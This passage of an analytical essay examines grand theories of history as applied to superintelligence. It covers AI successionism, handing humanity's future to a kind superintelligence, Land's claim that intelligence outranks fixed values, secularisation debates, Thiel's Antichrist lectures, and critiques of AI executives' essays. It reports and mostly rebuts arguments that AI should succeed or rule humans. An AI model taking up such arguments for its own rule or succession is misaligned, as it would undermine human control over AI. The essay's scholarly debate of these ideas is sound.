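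Patel made the stronger argument in this exchange. The comparison with children also leaves out that a child takes about twenty years to grow up, among adults who can restrain him, and ends up roughly as strong as everyone else. This makes it safe to raise children without an off button.

Near the end of the interview, Sutton suggested, more usefully, that change should be voluntary. By that standard, the present race is hard to defend, since most Americans want proof of safety first.

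Sutton also thinks it would be wrong to keep powerful AI systems as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* If the systems have feelings or interests, he may well be right. But freeing them wouldn't require making them rulers. A defender of succession could answer that equal rights would still make them rulers, because a trillion AI copies with one vote each would outvote eight billion people. This is a serious problem, but it is a better reason to avoid creating a trillion such voters than to let them rule.

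Another argument is that better minds would make the universe better. That depends on which qualities make a mind better, since an AI could be far more capable than we are and still leave the universe worse off. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander says he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were distinct individuals, and he also considers whether they would be conscious and curious and make art. He points out that even an AI that wanted only paperclips would study physics, because physics would help it make them. The same AI might have no use for music, and it might not be conscious.

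Panickssery would not choose the successors even if they had all these qualities. In *Why I am not a successionist*, she agrees that it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable. But she would rather have our actual descendants spread through space, even if they did so more slowly and the total amount of good were smaller. Someone who counts everyone's welfare equally will find this hard to accept. This is a disagreement about values, and being sure who will win doesn't help to settle it.

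A preference for our descendants also leaves open how much they may change. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many people who reject replacement by AI still want "posthumans" to take over from our species, as long as these are transformed versions of people. That condition is important if the goal is for somebody alive today to carry on, but if the goal is to preserve the human species, replacement by uploaded minds might be nearly as bad as replacement by AIs that were never human.

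### Is intelligence its own highest goal?

Nick Land's argument for welcoming superintelligence doesn't depend on its being kind, conscious or related to us. He made it in "Will-to-Think", an essay on his blog *Xenosystems*, in reply to a thought experiment about Gandhi. In the original version, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die and knows the pill would lead him to kill. The example is meant to show that an intelligent agent will normally protect its goals from change.

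Land changes the pill. It would now make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also change his values in ways that he couldn't foresee without taking it. Land's argument for taking it runs roughly as follows:

1. Gandhi has to think in order to decide whether to take the pill.
2. If he argues against taking it, he is already trusting thought to give the right answer.
3. He therefore can't consistently place any fixed value above thinking.
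4. People and machines that limit their thinking will lose to those that don't.

Land concludes that whatever we want, we should want greater intelligence first.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2. I can rely on a map to find the hospital without caring about maps more than about my health. Gandhi can likewise trust thought as a guide to what matters without making it the only thing that matters. He also has more than two options, since he could look for a pill with milder side effects or spend a few years studying ethics before deciding.

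Land's argument is even weaker when the intelligence belongs to someone else. I should listen to a doctor who understands my illness better than I do, but only if she is trying to cure me. If she has been paid to poison me, her intelligence makes her more dangerous.

Nick Bostrom named and defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. An extremely intelligent machine could therefore pursue curing diseases or making paperclips. If the thesis is true, creating greater intelligence doesn't guarantee progress toward anything we want.

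Land rejects the thesis. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all tend to preserve themselves, acquire resources and become more efficient. Land thinks these drives are the only real goals. In his view, every final goal in nature began as a means to survival and then grew out of proportion.

Land may be right about where goals come from, but a goal can persist when it no longer serves the process that produced it. Parental love evolved because it helped spread the parents' genes, yet people who adopt a child don't love the child as a means of spreading their genes. Omohundro's drives don't support Land either, because two machines could both seek electricity and use it for opposite purposes.

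Land's remaining reply is that an AI that pursues only its own intelligence would outcompete one that also has to make paperclips. But the handicap could be small. Suppose that one AI reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent a year, while another spends 1 percent of its income on paperclips and grows by 9.9 percent. After a century, the paperclip maker would be only about 9 percent smaller. It could avoid even this by making no paperclips until it had defeated its rivals. And if Land's pure intelligence did win, its victory would not in itself be a reason to favor it, as with the teacher and the tyranny.

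Land is partly right. People who think harder about their values often change them, and a simple mind can't have some goals. A rabbit, for example, can't want to end slavery. Bostrom's thesis is also only about which goals AI systems could have, not which they are likely to have. A philosopher who believes in objective moral truths can add that a superintelligence might discover them and act on them. This would be a strong reason to welcome it, but we would need some assurance that it would care about what it discovered, since people can know that fraud is wrong and still commit it.

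### Hastening the next stage

Some Marxists have had another reason for helping history along. In a speech in Brussels in January 1848, Karl Marx said he favoured free trade because it would worsen the conflict between workers and owners and so hasten the revolution. Deleuze and Guattari's wish to "accelerate the process" belongs to the same tradition. According to Williams, the critic Benjamin Noys reads this wish as a reply to Marx's remark that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. On this reading, Deleuze and Guattari want to break through that barrier by turning capitalism against itself.

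In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper attacked "moral futurism", his name for the view that the right standards are those of the side that is going to win. He considered it the old doctrine that might is right, with future might in place of present might. He argued that even if we knew what people would approve of in a hundred years, we would still have to decide whether to approve of it ourselves.

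A Marxist can answer that socialism deserves support because it would end exploitation. This is a good reply, but it no longer relies on the direction of history, since socialism would deserve the same support even if it were likely to lose.

Marx also suggested in the preface to *Capital* that a society which understands where it is going can shorten the birth pangs. If something good is certain to come and the wait is painful, there is good reason to speed it up. But even if an outcome is certain, we need separate evidence that it is good and that hurrying would help. Developing superintelligence faster might well increase the danger, because researchers would have less time to learn how to control it.

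Wrong predictions about the next stage of history can have terrible consequences. In October 1931 the communist politician Hermann Remmele told the German parliament that he wasn't afraid of the Nazis, because they would fail in office faster than any other government and the workers would then sweep them away. Popper thought this kind of confidence was one reason the communists resisted the Nazis so little.

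### If the winner is wiser than we are

Now suppose that the power taking over the teacher's country is far more intelligent than any human being. Its intelligence alone doesn't give her a reason to join it, since an intelligent power can still be tyrannical. But it might affect how much she should trust her own judgement. If a strong chess program rates her move as bad, she should assume it is bad, because the program is designed to find winning moves, which is what she wants too. If a superintelligence tells her that her moral views are mistaken, she should take this seriously only if she has good reason to think that it is looking for the truth and reporting it honestly. She can't rely on how convincing it sounds, because it could probably convince her of almost anything.

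If a superintelligence really were honest and kind, some people would want to give it control of humanity's future, a view known as "handoverism". Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover, and says the idea is extremely unpopular with the general public.

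Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, thinks we should refuse even a kind superintelligence. He starts from a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that, if we're lucky, the machines might keep us as pets. Sparrow draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, as Meckien (2024) explains in *Why We Shouldn't Want to Be the Pets of Super-intelligent Machines*. Pettit holds that a slave with a gentle master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. On this view, humanity would be unfree under a superintelligence even if it treated us well.

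Sparrow disputes the premise that a ruler's good intentions are enough. Sutton's partial answer is that most people already have very little control over their governments. That is true of each person alone, but large numbers of people acting together have voted governments out and overthrown dictators, which they could hardly do to a superintelligence. A supporter of handover could also say that freedom isn't everything, and that a kind master would be better than extinction or a human dictator. Sparrow shows that a handover would mean a serious loss of freedom, but someone facing those alternatives could reasonably accept it.

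Teslo describes a man at a leading AI laboratory who doesn't want a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently but would accept it, because he thinks nobody can stop superintelligence and he prefers being ruled to being killed. He distinguishes what will happen from what is good, but his choice is only as sound as his belief that nobody can stop superintelligence. If governments could still prevent it or delay it for decades, he has left out an option he might prefer to being ruled or being killed.

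## Theory or myth?

Some people at AI laboratories expect a power far wiser than any human to arrive soon and rule us, perhaps kindly. Christians have expected something similar for two thousand years. Many critics conclude from this resemblance that theories of superintelligence are religion in secular form. Some think the same of all grand theories of history.

A myth here means a shared story that gives events meaning and guides what people do, whether or not it is true. So calling a theory of history a myth doesn't refute it, and a good theory can become a myth for people who live by it.

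### Salvation without God

In *Meaning in History* (1949), the German philosopher Karl Löwith made the classic case that modern theories of history grew out of Jewish and Christian belief. He argued that the Greeks and Romans mostly saw history as a cycle in which cities and peoples grow, mature and decay. Jews and Christians believed instead that God had created the world and would end it, which made history a single story with a direction. Löwith thought that Condorcet, Hegel and Marx had kept this story but removed God. His best example was Marx, in whose theory he thought the working class takes the place of the chosen people and the classless society takes the place of the kingdom of heaven.

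The political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who had fled Vienna after the Nazis took over, was more worried about the consequences. In *The New Science of Politics* (1952) he went back to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century Italian abbot who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. Saint Augustine had taught Christians to expect no fulfilment within history, but Joachim expected a perfected age to begin soon on Earth. Voegelin saw the same pattern in Marx and in the Nazis' "Third Reich". He described them as "immanentizing the eschaton", which means trying to bring about through politics an end that Christians expect only beyond time. He warned that people who think they know the final state of history will treat anyone in the way as an obstacle to salvation.

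The warning is good, but the argument about ancestry is weaker. People divide all sorts of things into three, so a three-part history need not descend from an earlier one. Nor do all such theories have three parts, since Condorcet divided history into ten epochs and Kurzweil divides it into six.

David Noble, a historian of technology, extended the argument to engineers in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He traced a belief that useful inventions could help people recover what Adam lost in the Fall, from ninth-century monks through Francis Bacon to the space programme and AI. The crew of Apollo 8, for instance, read aloud from Genesis as they orbited the Moon on Christmas Eve 1968. But Soviet engineers had reached orbit eleven years earlier while working for an atheist state. A defender of Noble could reply that as a young man Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of rocket theory,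 knew Nikolai Fedorov, an Orthodox thinker who wanted science to raise the dead. Religion clearly inspired some of these people, but others did their work without it.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion who did fieldwork among roboticists at Carnegie Mellon, made the closest comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared the writings of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as the books of Daniel and Revelation.

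| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen world | Evil powers rule, and people suffer and die | Bodies age, and brains are slow and forgetful | Nobody sinned, and evolution is a success story |
| Coming event | God intervenes at a time only he knows | Machines overtake people, around 2045 for Kurzweil | People cause it, and the date can turn out wrong |
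| Transformed bodies | God raises the dead in bodies that never decay | People merge with machines or move their minds into them | It needs technology that works |
| The elect | God judges everyone and saves the faithful | People who live long enough can live for ever | Nobody judges anyone |

The likeness is sometimes even closer than the table suggests. Kurzweil, for example, has kept boxes of his late father's papers in the hope that AI can use them to create something like his father.

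The most important difference between Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045 and religious prophecy is that his can be checked when the date arrives. William Miller, an American preacher, convinced tens of thousands of people that Christ would return by 22 October 1844. When nothing happened, some of his followers decided that the predicted event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could check. Kurzweil's admirers may also make excuses if his prediction fails, but anyone will be able to see what computers can do by then.

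The comparison also fits some views of superintelligence much better than others. Teilhard was a priest, so finding religion in his view exposes nothing hidden. Land predicts an apocalypse in which nobody is saved. Rainey's warning that people could end up like mitochondria does not resemble any religion's heaven.

### Did progress come from Christianity?

The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg argued in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1983; first published in German in 1966) that Löwith had proved much less than he believed. "Secularisation" can mean the seizure of church property. When German princes took over the bishops' lands in Napoleon's time, a historian could identify the land, the old owner and the new one. Blumenberg wanted the same standard of proof for ideas. As VoegelinView points out, he did not dispute that Europe had become less religious. He objected to explaining modern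 ideas as Christian ones in disguise.

He saw two large differences between progress and the Christian end of the world. Christians expected God to break into history from outside, while believers in progress expect something they can already see happening to continue. Christians also came to fear the end more than they hoped for it. The first believers prayed for Christ to return, but the Church was soon praying for a delay. It is hard to see how this fear could have led to a cheerful belief in progress.

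Blumenberg also argued that the idea of progress had its own modern sources. One was astronomy. The stars shift against the calendar by only about one degree in 72 years, so an astronomer can measure the change well only by using observations from centuries earlier. Such knowledge depends on many generations, and the later ones have an advantage. Another source was a seventeenth-century quarrel among writers over whether modern authors could equal the ancients. The idea that progress has no end came from disappointment. René Descartes hoped to complete physics and medicine within his own lifetime, and when such hopes failed, people had to accept that the work would outlast them, which is why Blumenberg calls endless progress, at first, "a form of resignation".

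Blumenberg argues that Condorcet and Hegel claimed so much more than this because Christianity had taught Europeans to ask what history as a whole is for. They gave up the Christian answer but still felt obliged to answer the question, so they extended a modest idea about the growth of knowledge to all of history. He calls this "reoccupation".

The idea fits Kurzweil well. His charts of computing power come from engineering, not the Bible. But he also predicts a sixth epoch, in which intelligence spreads through the universe, and he treats this as the universe's purpose, which no chart of computing power could establish.

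Blumenberg probably separates the two traditions too neatly. In 1620 Francis Bacon put a verse from the Book of Daniel on the title page of his plan for a new science. The verse comes from a passage about the end of time and foretells that many will travel and knowledge will increase. Bacon evidently thought prophecy and research belonged together.

But even if Löwith were right about where the belief in progress came from, that wouldn't make the belief false. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. In 1965, two American radio astronomers reported a faint glow from every part of the sky, which the theory predicted and Hoyle's rival theory did not. That was evidence for the theory regardless of Lemaître's religion.

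An idea's origin does matter if people believe the idea only because they want to. Kevin Kelly suggested that if forecasters were hoping to escape death, they would tend to predict the Singularity for just before they expect to die. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked 95 forecasts of human-level AI and found no such pattern. But over a third of the forecasts put it 15 to 25 years away, although they came from different decades. That looks more like a habit among forecasters than a wish for eternal life, but it isn't a reason to trust their dates.

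### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, is open about his eschatology. He gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025 and spoke about the subject in Rome the following March. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is the false saviour who takes over the world before the end. Thiel fears that this figure will come from the people who want to stop superintelligence, rather than be a superintelligence itself.

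According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), Thiel described the Antichrist of this century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". This figure would talk constantly about Armageddon, promise "peace and safety", and so persuade frightened people to accept a world government. Thiel called Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "legionnaires" of the Antichrist. Fortune (2026) describes Thiel's Antichrist as a comforting administrator.

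Thiel leaves the outcome of history open. He borrows from Saint Paul the idea of a *katechon*, a power that holds the Antichrist back, and he thinks America could be either the katechon or the centre of the world state. He already sees tax treaties and the tracking of international payments as parts of an "Antichrist-like system". He offers no formula for resisting it, but tells his listeners that they have choices to make.

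Much of Thiel's argument does not depend on the Bible. Bostrom also thinks that a catastrophe might make people want a singleton, and that a bad singleton would be dangerous. Thiel treats this as the main danger. He is right that fear can lead people to give governments powers that those governments never give back.

Thiel's prediction fits past cases poorly, though. In 1987 governments frightened by the hole in the ozone layer agreed to phase out the chemicals that caused it. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the ozone layer began to recover, without a world government emerging. Thiel could rightly answer that policing AI would require far more surveillance than policing those chemicals, but that is an argument about how to design a treaty, not a reason to regard the people who propose one as servants of evil.

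The religious part mainly makes the theory harder to refute. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Thiel said that Nero, or perhaps Napoleon, was a "type" of the Antichrist. If both emperors qualify, so would almost any ambitious ruler, and a century without a world state would show only that the real Antichrist had yet to appear. Nor does the theory rule out the columnist Ross Douthat's suggestion to Thiel that the Antichrist might find Palantir's technology useful.

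### What the company leaders wrote

Many scholars now study the effects of stories about AI and leave aside whether the stories are true. Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) have attracted particular attention. Altman covers the path from the Stone Age to superintelligence in about a thousand words. Amodei's essay is roughly ten times as long and discusses disease, poverty and democracy in detail. He guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

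Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, reads the two essays side by side and finds the same four moves in both:

1. The author shows that he is too sensible for hype, and then makes enormous promises.
2. He presents AI as the next stage of a journey that humanity was already making.
3. He admits a risk and returns quickly to the benefits.
4. He describes a future that we can't reach without companies like his, while hardly mentioning the companies.

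Altman's road to the future is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", as if it had always been there and we only had to walk along it. Barkett argues that rival companies with different attitudes to risk would not write so similarly unless their position pushed them to. In his view, the companies need a story that makes their authority seem natural, because nobody elected them.

The four moves are easy to recognise once Barkett has pointed them out, but his explanation for them is less secure. Amodei worked at OpenAI until 2020, so the two essays are not independent. Barkett accepts that imitation may explain part of the likeness, but he does not compare them with essays by people in other positions. A cancer researcher's appeal for funds, for example, might well contain the first three moves.

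His account of the first move is also hard on Amodei, who wrote that he distrusts AI leaders who talk like prophets and worries about sounding like a propagandist. Barkett thinks this lets Amodei claim a prophet's authority while disowning it. But if Amodei had left out these doubts, he would simply have been a prophet. Barkett does propose a fair test, whether a writer's doubts narrow the claims that follow, and he thinks Amodei's don't. Yet Amodei says that humanity was heading towards democracy "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", which is a much weaker claim than destiny.

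Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, examined more texts. He listed 19 leading AI executives and investors, found 32 substantial texts they had published since 2017, and kept two each from the seven who had written most on the subject. He then labelled sentences that expressed the doctrine, an excessive faith in technology, or resisted it. Central beliefs and blunt dismissals counted double. He scored each text by subtracting the points against the doctrine from the points for it, per thousand words, so a text with 10 points for and 5 against would score 5.

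Ten of the 14 texts combined the belief that technology will bring about a nearly perfect world with the belief that it is the main or inevitable driver of progress. Thirteen texts acknowledged risks and then justified them or offered a solution, often a technical one. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* acknowledged no risks. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text. Sundar Pichai of Google, for example, argued in 2020 that governments should regulate AI, and in 2025 he wrote about a golden age of innovation.

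The phrase "main or inevitable" combines two different claims, so we can't tell how many of the ten texts treat progress as inevitable. Someone who thinks that vaccines and fertiliser did more than anything else to reduce child deaths may believe that technology is the main driver of progress without believing that anyone was bound to invent them. It is also unclear why proposing a solution after naming a risk should be suspicious, since doctors do the same when they diagnose and treat a patient. Pérez-Urbina doesn't report that a second reader labelled the sentences independently, and with 14 texts, a few different labels could change the totals.

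Pérez-Urbina puts *Machines of Loving Grace* in a milder class that he calls "benign techno-optimism", partly because texts of this kind deny that technology inevitably brings progress. Barkett finds a story of historical inevitability in the same essay. Both use critical discourse analysis, a method of reading texts for the power relations they support, but they reach nearly opposite conclusions about inevitability, which is the most important point.

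Inferring an author's motives from a text is harder still. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for *Noema*, O'Sullivan calls the prophecy of superintelligence a strategy for power. His best evidence is how people acted in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over concerns about his honesty. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors were gone. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was never about saving humanity; it was about profit."

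The episode shows that the board had less power than its investors and staff, but not what any of them believed, because employees who sincerely thought that Altman would save humanity would have followed him too. Other actions suggest that the fears are sincere. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. And a profit motive wouldn't make the warnings false, just as fire is dangerous even though companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of it.

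### Stories that help to make themselves true

In the 1990s Land and his colleagues at Warwick coined the word "hyperstition" for a fiction that makes itself real. Land's example was cyberspace, which science fiction made famous before much of it existed. The novels excited investors and programmers, who then built something like it.

The American sociologist Robert Merton had explained this in ordinary terms in 1948, though Land enjoyed making it sound like magic. In Merton's example, people wrongly believe that a solvent bank is about to fail, so they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Long before Merton, in a passage that Blumenberg quotes, Kant asked how anyone could write history in advance, and answered that it is possible if the soothsayer "himself causes and contrives the events".

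The chip industry planned around a forecast for decades. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, which he later revised to every two years. From the 1990s the industry published road maps based on the forecast, so that the makers of lenses, chemicals and machines would have the next generation ready at the same time. A company that planned for slower progress risked losing its customers. The trend on which Kurzweil based his law was therefore partly the result of thousands of engineers carrying out a plan.

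*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, is the object of "deep hype". Deep hype is a promise to transform civilisation at some unclear date, so it can attract money for much longer than ordinary hype, which fades if an expected product doesn't arrive soon. The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain deep hype, including what AGI means, when it will come, what it will be worth and who will govern it. According to press reports cited in the paper, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a different definition of AGI, based on whether it had earned at least $100 billion in profits.

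OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, the largest private funding round by a technology start-up until then. O'Sullivan explains how money on this scale could confirm the prophecy. Researchers follow the funding and leave other kinds of AI, governments hesitate to hold back their own companies, and "the future narrows to match the prediction". Belsunces Gonçalves adds that the hope that AGI will save us and the fear that it will kill us have the same political effect. Both make the companies that understand AGI seem indispensable and lead governments to consider fewer alternatives.

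This is plausible, but neither of them measures how much of the money came from the story. By early 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every week, and investors may have been responding to that instead. Belsunces Gonçalves also treats AGI as technically unfeasible, a judgement that looks poor in light of later progress. Some of the promises are also specific enough to check. He himself reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was an even chance of AGI by 2028.

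Even warnings can speed up what they warn against. In 2023 Altman said that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He credited Yudkowsky with getting people interested in AGI and helping DeepMind, whose first investors included Peter Thiel, to raise money when few investors took the idea seriously.

A story about the future can make what it predicts more likely without making itself true. Suppose that a project has a 10 percent chance of success if no investors believe in it and a 70 percent chance if they all do, with the chance rising evenly in between. A story that convinces 80 percent of them raises the chance to 58 percent. If investors then notice that they were too hopeful and only 58 percent still believe, the chance falls to 45 percent. The share of believers and the chance of success keep falling until both settle at 25 percent.

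Now suppose that the project needs an enormous data centre, which can be built only if more than half the investors join in. The project has a 5 percent chance of success if they don't and a 90 percent chance if they do. Either widespread doubt or widespread confidence would then prove justified, as in Merton's bank, and a persuasive enough story could determine which one takes hold. AI has probably become more like this as the data centres have grown.

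Belief in a technology is not enough to produce it if nobody knows how to build it. In 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year programme to build "fifth generation" computers that would reason and converse. The announcement alarmed Britain and the United States into launching large programmes of their own. All three countries spent a great deal of money because of this story, but none of them got the machines it had promised.

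A prophecy can also prevent what it predicts. In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that God will destroy their city in forty days. They believe him and mend their ways, so God spares the city, which makes Jonah furious. People who warn that superintelligence could kill everyone are mostly hoping that their warnings will prevent the disaster too, though unlike Jonah they would presumably be glad.

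### The four tests

A grand theory of history should have a mechanism, be open to refutation, succeed on new cases and keep fact apart from value.

| View | Mechanism | What would count against it | New cases | Fact and value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution leads to machine minds | People use good tools to make better ones | Decades without progress in computing | Good on hardware; only one species has built machines | Moravec and Sutton mix them |
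| Humanity is becoming one organism | Selection among groups that reproduce | AI-run organisations that never copy themselves | Works for cells and insects, not yet for people | Rainey separates them; Heylighen doesn't |
| Capital is itself an AI | Trade pays for technology, which extends trade | A limit on AI that holds for fifty years | Right about commercial AI; no sign yet that consumption is shrinking | Land mixes them |
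| Automation ends capitalism | Competition makes owners replace workers | High profits with hardly any workers | Right about machines, poor on falling profits | Cohen separates them better than Marx |
| Modernity ends in one centre of control | Computers and records make control cheaper | More independent states despite better computers | Works for chain stores, not for states since 1945 | Bostrom separates them |

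All five views propose a mechanism, which Hegel did not. These mechanisms are the strongest parts of the views as theory. Tools help people make better tools, competition pushes owners to replace workers, and computers let a head office run more shops. But someone could accept all these claims without knowing how history will end.

A theory usually starts to become a myth when a writer extends its mechanism to the whole of history. Moravec's forecast of computer speeds was a successful theory. The belief that life has been working towards machines for four billion years gives the forecast a grander meaning but no additional support. Similarly, the biology of how separate organisms become one shows what a human superorganism would require, but the claim that humanity is already turning into one goes beyond that biology. Land's feedback loop between trade and technology is worth taking seriously,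 at least where he says what would keep it going, but his invasion from the future is only a memorable myth.

The Marxist claim that full automation must destroy profits is different, because it is a proper theory that fails. The arithmetic of Okishio and Steedman counts against it, and it could survive only as a hope or a warning. Bostrom's singleton is a forecast, so it belongs in neither group, though it may take thousands of years to test.

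A myth can still be worth having, and we can judge it by what it leads people to do. German communists were confident that history was on their side, which helped persuade them that they could safely wait for Hitler to fail. Condorcet was just as confident. He wrote his book in hiding and ended it by describing the future of humanity as a refuge where the memory of his persecutors could not follow him. He died in a prison cell in March 1794, before the book was published. His belief comforted him and helped him finish the book, though it didn't make the future he predicted any more likely.
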